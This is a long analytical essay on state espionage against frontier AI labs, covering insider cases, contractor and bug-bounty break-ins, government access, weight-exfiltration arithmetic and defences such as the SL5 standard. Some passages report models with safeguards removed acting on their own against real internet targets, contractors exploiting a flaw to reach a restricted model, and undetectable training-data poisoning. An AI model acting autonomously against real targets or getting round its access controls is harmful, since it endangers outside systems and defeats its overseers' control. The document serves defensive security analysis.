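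On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint, which accuses him of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors say cameras filmed him on several days near a meeting room that he had no authority to enter or attend meetings in. On 5 October he allegedly went in and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff found his wallet and a second, similar recorder in an unattended bag in another room.

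The complaint also alleges that Alfozan used a workplace tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and that someone used an account in his wife's name to ask a chatbot about building a recorder. Investigators found one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for him, his wife and a third family member, according to Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*.

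Officials first described an effort to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Within a week, prosecutors also told a judge that Alfozan had Saudi backing and should stay in custody because he might flee, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026). *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Office Allegedly Had Saudi Backing* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that their filing cited as evidence his contact with a member of the royal family and a one-way ticket for his family that a Saudi official had paid for.

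This evidence suggests a relationship with people in the Saudi government. It doesn't show that any of them asked for the recordings, and Saudi officials pay for some citizens' travel for innocent reasons. The October charge is about intercepting conversations, so a jury could convict Alfozan without deciding whether Saudi Arabia was involved.

By late November, prosecutors were also alleging that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). A judge nevertheless released him on bond, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). In early December, prosecutors asked a judge to revoke the $1 million bond and return him to custody, citing his extensive ties to Saudi Arabia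 (KQED, 2026, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*; Focal News, 2026, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*). His lawyer says he has complied with every condition (Focal News, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

OpenAI found the recorder in about two days, whereas Saudi Arabia's access to Twitter lasted about a year and ended only after a warning from Western intelligence. But someone can come across a recorder in a room. If Alfozan also copied files, the copying may have started earlier and gone unnoticed for longer.

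### Trade secrets, hackers and contractors

A court has decided one important case. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. The files were mainly about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. During that time he was secretly working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. Google discovered the uploads in December 2023, about nineteen months after they began.

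In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, but not that China's government recruited him or directed the theft. Ding took information about hardware and infrastructure, which would help a rival train its own models but would not give it Google's models.

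The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work in early 2023 and had taken details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to the newspaper. Executives told the staff and the board but not the FBI or the public, which learned of the intrusion more than a year later and only because people inside the company talked to a reporter. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise. No criminal case over the intrusion has become public.

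In September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They had permission, because the effort was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws so that a company can fix them (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). Getting into a company is easier than getting terabytes of weights out of it, so the test does not show that the researchers could have stolen a model. But it raises a doubt about RAND's attacker classes, which are based partly on how many skilled people an operation needs. RAND assumed ten experienced professionals for an OC3 operation, and a capable AI model may let three people do more of that work.

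Outsiders have also gained access to Anthropic's models through its suppliers. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to the models. They could use Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking skills, for about two weeks before Anthropic found out. Anthropic then cut off their access within 90 minutes, and says that they reached neither weights nor customer data.

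Spying allegations also involve Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that labs use to train their models. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they help companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives say the help is often one-sided. As of November 2026 the allegations were unproven, so they are much weaker evidence than the verdict against Ding.

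The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, and the best-documented incidents since December 2025 don't change that finding. The contractors used Anthropic's model without copying it, and prosecutors accuse Alfozan of taking recordings, files and photographs. Public evidence shows people targeting conversations, plans and technical know-how, which are easier to take than a model.

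### Guarding against spies

The labs have started to treat their own staff and offices as targets. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November 2026 that relied largely on people familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. It has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tented areas. It also keeps rooms for outside visitors in a separate area from private meeting rooms, with different entry rules for each.

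Meta's laboratory for its most advanced models has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It told a newspaper that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for misuse by insiders.

Anthropic also warned investors about spies before its shares began trading in November 2026. In its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it wrote that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It added that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in such filings, but Anthropic described the false applicants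 as something that had happened. It did not say in the filing whether any of them were hired. The warning fits Mandiant's finding that North Korean IT workers had typically spent about four months inside the companies that hired them before anyone noticed.

Vetting can expose a false identity, but Alfozan and the two Twitter employees applied under their own names. Separate offices can keep ordinary staff away from sensitive conversations, though prosecutors say Alfozan entered a room where he had no right to be. Monitoring may catch an employee who passed a background check and changed sides later, which is the risk Anthropic described to investors.

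Former intelligence officers know how foreign agencies recruit people and get into buildings. Several of those working with the labs also had long careers in the US government. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, who used to run the NSA, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. There is no public evidence that either company gave an agency improper access through them. But they were not hired to keep the US government out, and a lab that wanted to resist a secret government request would probably also want advisers without such ties.

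### What governments can already reach

The American government has several open ways to access the labs' models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give an institute within NIST access to major new models before and after release, so that officials can test them for dangerous abilities. Testing normally means sending the model questions and tasks, which does not require a copy of the weights. It still shows officials what a lab can do before competitors or the public know.

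Britain also tests American models. In July 2026 its AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models, including Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed and an OpenAI model with its hacking filters off. In ten of the runs, models acted on their own against real targets on the internet. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its August report, so for a while a foreign government knew more than Anthropic did about how Anthropic's own model had behaved.

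Classified work puts model weights on clouds that serve government agencies. In February 2026 Anthropic listed a version of Claude called Claude Gov, whose extra training for national security work makes it refuse fewer requests. It ran on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds for American agencies, and every user needed at least a Secret clearance. The most capable version was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not Anthropic's best model at the time. Anthropic said it did not monitor how officials used Claude Gov.

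Running a model on a classified cloud requires storing a copy of its weights there. This does not by itself give an agency the right or the technical means to copy them, and Amazon runs the machines. But the lab has fewer ways to monitor activity on a classified network than in its own data centres.

The government can also restrict who else uses a model. The export-control order that cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 in June 2026 took effect long before a lawsuit could have stopped it. Officials with a legal basis can therefore make a lab change its service almost immediately.

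The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began when Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and in mid-November the appeals court's ruling still stood, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

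The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Pentagon was wary of a trusted vendor, as the buyers of Crypto AG's machines should have been. A government that fears what a lab might change has a reason to hold the weights itself, so that it has a copy of the model the lab can't alter.

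## Which defences would have caught these cases, and which of them labs can use

Many of the firms in these cases had some protection. Juniper had a certificate from an accredited laboratory, Vodafone Greece ran routine checks on its exchanges, and Crypto AG employed engineers who could tell a weak design from a strong one. The cases offer a rough test of stronger defences. A defence passes if it would probably have enabled the firm or its customers to discover or avoid the compromise, whether or not the operation was lawful. The results are judgements about what would have happened.

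### Checks on the owner and the product

An ownership check traces who controls a supplier, who finances it and which contracts it depends on. This would have been difficult with Crypto AG, whose real owners hid their identities even from their own lawyers and had Siemens ready to pose as the owner. A government could have refused to buy from any firm with anonymous owners, but it would have had to give up a respected Swiss supplier on suspicion alone. At RSA, an auditor might have noticed that one contract brought in more than a third of what a division had earned the previous year, but customers could not have seen this.

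The leading labs' investors are mostly well known, but a known investor can still do harm. RAND describes an investor who proposes a partnership with another institution, which then gets legitimate access to the lab. RAND's SL4 benchmark therefore includes vetting investors and others in positions of influence. Smaller suppliers need this vetting more. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) extends the vetting to suppliers' own suppliers, several steps back. Such reviews check for foreign ownership, so an American lab could approve a supplier that an American agency secretly controlled.

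Independent review, in which outside experts read a product's design and source code, would almost certainly have exposed ANOM, whose app contained a routine for copying every message. It would probably have exposed Crypto AG's early electronic machines too, because one of the firm's own engineers worked out how to break its leading model. The later designs were harder to fault, and a reviewer who found a flaw could not have told whether it was deliberate. Review also helps only if someone acts on the findings, and NIST kept recommending Dual_EC_DRBG for six years after outside researchers had described the possible backdoor.

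A lab can make its code easier to review by keeping it small. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, programs that handle the weights offer only simple kinds of access and use as little outside software as possible. Reviewers cannot read weights as they read code, so they also need to see the training data and records of how the lab trained the model.

Reviewing source code is little use if the firm ships a program built from different code. Programmers turn source code into a program by "building" it, and a build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it gets an identical file. Customers can then compare the program they received with one built from the reviewed source. This comparison would have revealed the altered updates at Ghost. Review and reproducible builds together would have worked well against ANOM, because reviewers could have found the copying routine if it was in the published source,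 and the files would not have matched if it was missing.

Juniper is a less certain case because the intruders reportedly changed the code on the server where the company prepared its releases. A build from that code would have matched the altered product, so the comparison could have revealed the change only with a clean copy of the source held elsewhere.

Labs can use reproducible builds for the software that serves a model. It is harder to check a training run this way, because repeating it would cost about as much as the original and might not produce identical weights. Labs can still check that every server loads the same finished weights file, though this would not reveal tampering during training.

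### Records that an intruder cannot rewrite

In a tamper-evident log, nobody can change or delete an old entry without leaving a trace. One way to build such a log is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, and to keep a copy on machines that another team controls. RAND's SL2 includes logs that staff can add to but not edit, and its SL4 includes hardware protection for them.

Such logs would have helped the investigators in Athens, who lost evidence when Vodafone wiped two servers. They might not have exposed the taps any sooner, because the intruders' software started taps without creating the usual records. In the Juniper case, log copies stored away from the firewalls could have preserved traces of anyone who used the master password.

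Twitter had a different problem. Some records of Ali Alzabarah's searches evidently existed, because prosecutors could count the users whose data he had opened and date the searches to the day. But the company apparently acted only after a warning from outside. An automatic alarm for any engineer who opened thousands of accounts would probably have caught him.

Storing logs costs a lab little compared with training. Deciding what to record is harder, because detailed logs of customers' conversations would give a spy another copy to steal.

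### Limits on outgoing data

A lab can monitor data leaving its network for unusual patterns, and it can cap how much leaves. Monitoring helped T-Mobile's staff find the Salt Typhoon hackers. It might also have exposed the Belgacom intruders, although their malware sent data out during office hours to blend in.

A cap on outbound data would have done little in most of these cases because the attackers needed to take so little. GCHQ could collect thousands of SIM keys from a few emails, and a dissident's phone number fits in a text message. Model weights are large, so a cap gives labs a defence that phone companies didn't have.

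Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* gives the largest models between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the permitted rate gives the time the file needs to leave:

| Permitted rate | Time for two terabytes to leave |
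|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1 day 20 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18½ days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | About 5 years |

These times assume that the thief gets the whole allowance and does not compress the file. The median espionage case in Mandiant's figures lasted 122 days, long enough to send out about two thirds of the file at 1 megabit per second. The hackers behind BRICKSTORM stayed for 393 days on average, long enough to take the whole file at that rate but less than a quarter of it at 100 kilobits per second.

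The cap has to cover every route out. Suppose a lab limits its main link to 1 megabit per second but forgets a maintenance link that runs at 1 gigabit. The file can leave through the maintenance link in under four and a half hours. Ten links capped at 1 megabit each would together let it out in 18½ days. The file could also be taken from backups in a less protected building, or carried out on a disk in somebody's bag without touching the network.

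How tight a cap a lab can use depends on what the model is for. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a research team. A public service that sends 50 tokens a second to each of a million people needs about 1.6 gigabits per second. At that rate, an attacker could send out the file in under three hours. The lab could divide the traffic among many sites with a lower cap on each, but it would have more copies of the weights to guard.

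The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Going by the arithmetic, each side seems right about a different kind of system. Thiergart and colleagues apply a cap only to models that a lab keeps off the internet. They want hardware to enforce it, so that it holds even if monitoring fails, and they let each lab set the figure. To stay under the limit, a lab could send only a model's final answer across the boundary, without its intermediate reasoning.

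### Limits on what one employee can do

Two-person approval is hardest to bypass when each person holds half of a cryptographic key, because neither half works alone. Requiring approval would probably have stopped Alzabarah, who would have needed a colleague to approve thousands of searches that his job did not call for. It might have helped at Juniper, if a second engineer had asked why somebody was replacing a constant. At Belgacom, GCHQ hacked three engineers, so it could perhaps have used one engineer's access to approve a request made with another's.

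Requiring a second person's approval is tiresome in practice. Emergencies happen at night, when a second person may be hard to reach, and people who approve fifty requests a day stop reading them. The rule also assumes that the second person is free to refuse. At Yahoo, the chief executive had reportedly approved the email search, so an engineer asked to approve its installation would have had little reason to object.

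Reducing the number of people with access works earlier in an attack, since a spy gains little by recruiting or hacking an employee who has no access. Neither of the Twitter employees needed to see dissidents' private details for his ordinary work, so tighter permissions would probably have stopped both. Some of RAND's experts insisted that labs cannot secure their weights unless they cut the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let researchers use the weights through a narrow interface that returns results but not the file itself.

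Vetting tries to identify risky people before they get access. Thiergart and colleagues' scheme sorts every job into five sensitivity levels. All employees complete a form modelled on the US security clearance questionnaire, and the lab screens them again every 13 to 18 months, or more often at higher levels. People in more sensitive jobs also have interviews, face limits on second jobs, and must report foreign contacts and travel. If Ahmad Abouammo, who accepted an expensive watch from a Saudi official, had obeyed a duty to report foreign contacts, it might have caught him. Linwei Ding's work for two Chinese companies would have broken the limits on second jobs, but he was already hiding it from Google.

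A background check also assumes that an employee who helps a spy knows it. RAND points out that recruiters don't have to reveal whom they work for. An employee who thinks their lab is too secretive might help someone posing as a transparency campaigner and never learn that this person works for a foreign state.

Vetting staff creates files that would be dangerous if stolen. Ladish (2024) notes in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office. The clearance forms ask about debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts, which would help a foreign intelligence service recruit employees as spies. A lab that asked its staff the same questions would have to guard the answers almost as carefully as its weights.

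### Ways to report doubts

Employees noticed something wrong in at least four of the cases. Crypto AG's researchers suspected their own machines, some Juniper engineers worried about the random number generator, an AT&T technician saw the splitters, and Yahoo's security team found the email scanner. None of these arrangements ended because of an internal complaint.

A protected channel lets employees report such doubts without risking their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put one at the second of their five levels for protecting research secrets, so it is one of the cheaper measures. Its value depends on who receives the reports. Swiss police investigated Crypto AG twice without success, and during the second investigation Swiss intelligence was hiding the truth from them. Reports at a lab should therefore go to someone who can inspect the systems and does not answer to the managers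 or officials involved.

Even then, a channel doesn't help against a break-in that no employee has noticed. A secret order may also forbid the few people who know about it from telling the person who runs the channel.

### Weights that stay encrypted in use

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt weights before using them, and anyone who controls the machine could then copy them. Anthropic judges methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers too immature for frontier-scale models. Confidential computing is the practical alternative. The weights arrive encrypted, and a protected part of the hardware decrypts them where the machine's operators cannot read them. Before the lab sends the decryption key, the hardware proves which software it is running, a step called remote attestation.

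The nearest equivalent in the phone cases is end-to-end encryption. It would have made the copied calls in Athens unintelligible and limited what AT&T's splitters could reveal. EncroChat's phones already used it, so the police took the messages from the phones themselves. In Crypto AG's and Juniper's products, the encryption was itself the weak point.

Labs could gain a good deal from confidential computing because they rent many of their machines. If a government served a secret order on the owner of a data centre, the owner could hand over only encrypted weights and conversations. But the lab would still hold the keys, so the government could then serve an order on the lab.

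Nearly all of RAND's experts saw the technology as an important next step, although it was not ready for full-scale use in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues found that gaps remained in 2026. The protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly depend on the computer's main processor, and chipmakers generally do not promise that their protections will withstand physical attacks on the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues also want AI chips to accept only firmware, the software built into a device, that the manufacturer has signed. This keeps intruders out, but it makes the manufacturer a trusted vendor much like Crypto AG. An agency that secretly made the manufacturer sign altered firmware could switch off the other protections.

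### Publishing what governments ask for

A company can report how many government demands it receives and what kind they are. This is the only one of these defences aimed directly at the home state, which largely controls it. American companies may publish only broad ranges, so an order to search everyone's email looks the same in the total as an order about one account. Honest reporting by AT&T or Yahoo might have started a public argument years earlier if the law had allowed it.

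A lab has more freedom to say in advance what it will not do. Apple says it has never built a master key, and it withdrew a feature in Britain rather than weaken it, so customers could tell that something had happened. A lab could make similar public promises about altering models or handing over weights. Such promises would not reveal a secret order, but they would make silent compliance riskier for the lab's reputation and its lawyers.

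### The defences against the cases

| Defence | Probably would have caught | Might have helped | Probably would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and funding checks | None | Crypto AG, RSA | Juniper, Belgacom, Twitter, Yahoo |
| Independent review | ANOM, early Crypto AG machines | RSA, Juniper | Vodafone Greece, Belgacom, Gemalto, Twitter |
| Reproducible builds | Ghost; ANOM, together with review | Juniper | Crypto AG, RSA, Belgacom, Twitter |
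| Tamper-evident logs | Twitter, with an alarm attached | Vodafone Greece, Juniper | Crypto AG, RSA, Gemalto, AT&T |
| Monitoring and caps on outgoing data | None | Belgacom, Salt Typhoon | Crypto AG, Gemalto, Twitter, AT&T |
| Two-person approval | Twitter | Juniper, Belgacom | Crypto AG, Vodafone Greece, AT&T, Yahoo |
| Fewer people with access | Twitter | Belgacom | Crypto AG, AT&T, Yahoo |
| Staff vetting | None | Twitter | Crypto AG, Vodafone Greece, Belgacom, Yahoo |
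| Protected reporting | None | Crypto AG, Juniper, AT&T, Yahoo | Vodafone Greece, Belgacom, Gemalto |
| Encryption in use, or between handsets | Vodafone Greece | Belgacom, AT&T | Crypto AG, Juniper, EncroChat |
| Disclosure of government demands | None | AT&T, Yahoo | Crypto AG, RSA, Belgacom, Twitter |

Probably no single defence would have caught more than two of the cases. Salt Typhoon appears only once because its hackers mostly used known flaws, and installing updates promptly is the best protection against those.

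Technical monitoring fails when the owner or the home state is the intruder, because its warnings go to people who already know about the intrusion or have to obey the intruder. Yahoo's security team found the email scanner, but management had already approved it. At Crypto AG, the managers who would have received any warning worked for the owners.

Outside review has the opposite weakness, because it can miss staff who misuse a tool that works as designed. An auditor who examined Twitter's software in 2015 would have found a tool that let staff look up accounts and worked as intended. The problem was who used it and why, which only people inside the company could see.

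A lab that mainly fears foreign spies should therefore spend first on access limits, alarms and caps on outbound data. A lab that fears its own government needs arrangements that outsiders can inspect and managers cannot quietly reverse.

### The SL5 standard

The most detailed plan for resisting the strongest states comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. About 100 specialists work on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier labs, and the people it thanks include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. They adapted 43 controls in ten families from a NIST catalogue that many high-security organisations already use:

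| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two people approve sensitive operations on weights |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software runs beside the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity before they receive data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Double-door entrances stop people from following others in |
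| Programme management | 1 | A team from several departments handles insider threats |
| Personnel security | 3 | Staff undergo repeated screening |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts specify the security features of chips |
| Supply-chain risk management | 9 | Inspectors look for tampering and counterfeit parts |
| System and communications protection | 11 | Hardware caps outgoing data |
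| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips reject code without a valid signature |

The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The 43 controls are only those that take years to prepare, and a lab would need many more. Chip designers have to build in security features before manufacturing begins, so labs must ask for them while the chip is still being designed. Secure buildings take a long time to plan and build. A vetting system needs trained staff and a lot of legal work, particularly in states such as California and Illinois that restrict how employers monitor people.

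The design centres on "Weight Enclaves", sealed areas for the machines that use the most sensitive models. Each enclave occupies a single building and belongs to a larger network with no connection to the internet. Staff can reach that network only from windowless rooms where phones, cameras and microphones are forbidden. Anything too large for the outbound cap has to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could rule out training one model across several sites.

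The standard requires two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, on a link between two buildings. If customers of Crypto AG or Juniper had done this, one rigged device would not have exposed their messages. The rule protects less against an agency with influence over both suppliers, and leaked documents suggest that the CIA and the BND approached every new firm in the encryption market.

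A public chatbot could not run inside such a network. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own research and whose best model is more valuable used internally than sold. For models that answer questions from outside, RAND has designed secure data centres that operators could build now with proven technology. These centres would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed in, so RAND suggests them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

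The draft acknowledges that some problems remain unsolved. Nobody can yet reliably detect training data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. It is uncertain whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a top-priority state operation, or whether a certificate signed by a lab's own security chief means much. For several of these problems, Thiergart and colleagues suggest help from the government, including encryption devices that the NSA has certified. Such help is sensible against a foreign state, but a lab that wanted protection from its home state would have to treat it as a risk, because the NSA supplied designs to Crypto AG and edited the standard that contained Dual_EC_DRBG.

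### Protecting research ideas

None of this architecture, including the outbound cap, stops a researcher from explaining a discovery in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss such "algorithmic insights", the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that progress in these methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

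They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal an insight. They added six of these, such as reading over somebody's shoulder or getting a former employee to talk, because people can communicate insights easily. The experts worried most about human contact, including staff who reveal information by accident. Several methods, including social engineering and using exposed passwords, seemed feasible even for amateurs.

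The main defence is compartmentalisation, in which a lab divides its secrets into groups and tries to ensure that nobody knows them all. At the second of five security levels, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third level adds formal lists and separate confidentiality agreements. At the fourth, encryption separates the groups, two people must be present to access the most sensitive material, and staff take compulsory holidays so that a stand-in might notice anything odd. At the fifth, the lab bans remote work on protected insights, restricts travel, allows nobody to belong to more than one of the top groups and may provide living quarters on site.

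Compartmentalisation would limit the damage a recruited employee could do, but it would also help an agency hide something inside the lab. Similar secrecy kept most of Crypto AG's staff from learning who designed its algorithms. A lab that adopts the higher security levels needs at least a few trusted people, outside the chain of command, who can inspect every compartment.

### A national effort

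The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that companies will not buy enough security by themselves, because a backdoor that a foreign state planted in a model for wartime use would not hurt the lab's peacetime profits. Competition also discourages any one lab from spending heavily on protection. Similarly, Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team, thought in February 2024 that commercial incentives might get a lab to SL3 or perhaps SL4. Ladish's admittedly rough guess was that SL5 might cost a third of a lab's budget.

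IFP proposes a two- to three-year "sprint" led by the White House, with work in five areas:

- software, including tools that rewrite insecure code or prove that it behaves as intended
- hardware, including tamper-resistant chips and a map of the whole supply chain
- personnel, including better background checks, which may need changes to employment law
- facilities, starting with small pilot sites and leading to full SL5 data centres
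- security operations, including quarterly attacks on important AI systems by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to test their defences

The data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them the way contractors run the national laboratories. IFP presents all this as a way for the country to develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them, without slowing AI in the meantime.

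The economic reasoning is persuasive, and the government has skills that no lab can buy. But the proposal comes from people who helped define the security levels, so it is not independent support for them. It deals almost entirely with foreign attackers and rogue employees. It would put weights in government-owned buildings and have American intelligence agencies practise breaking into the systems around them. It does not discuss how to stop those agencies from copying or altering a model, so Congress would have to add safeguards against this if it funded the plan.

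### The price in speed and openness

The lower levels cost little and mostly consist of good habits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the friction to become noticeable at their third level, and expect the fourth and fifth to completely change how a lab works. Their experts disagreed about whether to pay for strict measures, though both sides accepted that the threat was real and the measures expensive. Specialists from ordinary cybersecurity often doubted the need for soundproofed and shielded rooms, which most of those with an intelligence background considered essential.

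The enclaves would hamper researchers' daily work. Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive programming inside them, and all code must pass tests and be signed before it runs there. They allow quicker experiments elsewhere on the closed network, but experiments that need direct access to the weights would still have to wait for these checks. They also haven't settled how to screen staff who aren't US citizens, on whom labs rely heavily.

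Secrecy also has drawbacks for the public. Some insights would help outside scientists and safety researchers, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately take no position on which ones a lab should keep secret. Sealed rooms and divided knowledge also make work harder for auditors, whose access is the best protection against a dishonest owner or a secret deal with a government. Remote attestation could ease this conflict by letting a chip prove to an outsider which software it is running without revealing the weights, though the outsider would still have to trust the chip's maker.

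## How likely it is that a state has or will get access to a frontier lab

Whether a lab should pay that price in speed and openness depends on how likely a state is to get in. A single probability would be misleading, because it would put a routine surveillance order in the same category as the theft of an unreleased model. It is more useful to ask six questions: whether the home state or a foreign state has copied weights, read traffic or altered a model. The three kinds of access need strict definitions:

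- Copying means secretly obtaining a complete, usable copy of a model that the lab has not published. Weights that a lab itself puts on a government cloud don't count.
- Reading means secretly following users' conversations or the staff's internal messages for at least a month. Secret intelligence orders count, but an ordinary search warrant that comes out in court does not.
- Altering means secretly changing a model that the lab then uses or sells.

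The home state here is the United States, and access at any of five American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI) counts as a yes. This makes a yes more likely than if only one lab counted. If each lab independently faced a 6% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27%. In practice the combined chance is somewhat lower because the risks are linked, since a method that works against one lab may work against the others.

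### How closely the past cases match

Frontier labs resemble the compromised communications firms in several ways. They keep something valuable in a few places, few outsiders can check how well they guard it, and states badly want it. The match is still much closer for some questions than for others:

| Question | Closest past cases | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign state reads traffic | Belgacom, Salt Typhoon, Twitter | Well, since the goal is the same |
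| Foreign state copies weights | Gemalto | Partly, since one copy was enough but the files were tiny |
| Foreign state alters a model | Juniper | Partly, since a few changed constants are simpler than a changed model |
| Home state reads traffic | AT&T, Yahoo, Lavabit | Well, since the same government has similar legal powers |
| Home state copies weights | None | No comparison |
| Home state alters a model | RSA | Poorly, since RSA only had to make an existing component the default |

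The main difference between stealing weights and eavesdropping is that the thief can leave as soon as the file is out. After that, the lab's other defences no longer matter, as RAND's Sella Nevo explains in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. How long past intruders went undetected is therefore a poor guide to whether a theft would succeed, and a lab that finds its intruder after a month may be too late to stop the theft.

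The thief also has to move far more data, which RAND expects will make theft easier to monitor or prevent. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) compares two terabytes of weights with the one kilobyte that could hold a valuable part of a month's research secrets. Dean puts the difference at about a million times, but these figures give two billion. But the size of the file protects a lab only where the lab controls every route by which data can leave. The think tank IAPS warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that many new AI data centres will be outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable.

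Labs also expect attacks, while Vodafone Greece and Twitter apparently weren't looking for spies. Expecting attacks should help, but it hasn't always been enough. Ladish recalls in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, and China still stole many of the plans and built a similar aircraft. The F-35 is in some ways a closer comparison than any phone company, because the United States knew that other states wanted the plans. But a thief would need a more complete copy of the weights, because half a weights file is close to useless, while an engineer can still learn a lot from half the drawings of an aircraft.

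### What the lack of a public case shows

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has copied a frontier model's weights. How far this silence should lower an estimate depends on how likely a theft would be to stay secret. Call the probability before considering the silence p, and the probability that the access would still be secret s. If no access occurred, there is nothing to reveal. Bayes' rule then gives:

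Probability of access, given silence = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + 1 − p)

This illustration assumes a 30% chance that a state gets access (p) and an 80% chance that the access stays secret (s). Out of 1,000 cases, a state gets access in 300, and the access stays secret in 240 of those. The public hears nothing in these 240 cases or in the 700 without access, so a state has access in 240 of the 940 cases where the public hears nothing, or about 26%. If s is only 20%, a state has access in 60 of 760 such cases, or about 8%.

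| Starting probability (p) | If s is 20% | If s is 50% | If s is 80% | If s is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 30% | 8% | 18% | 26% | 29% |
| 60% | 23% | 43% | 55% | 59% |

In this table, the starting probability, p, affects the result more than s does. Silence multiplies the odds of access by s, so raising s from 20% to 80% makes the odds four times higher, while raising p from 10% to 60% makes them more than thirteen times higher. When s is 80% or more, people end up roughly where they started, so someone who starts at 10% and someone who starts at 60% will still disagree after taking the silence into account.

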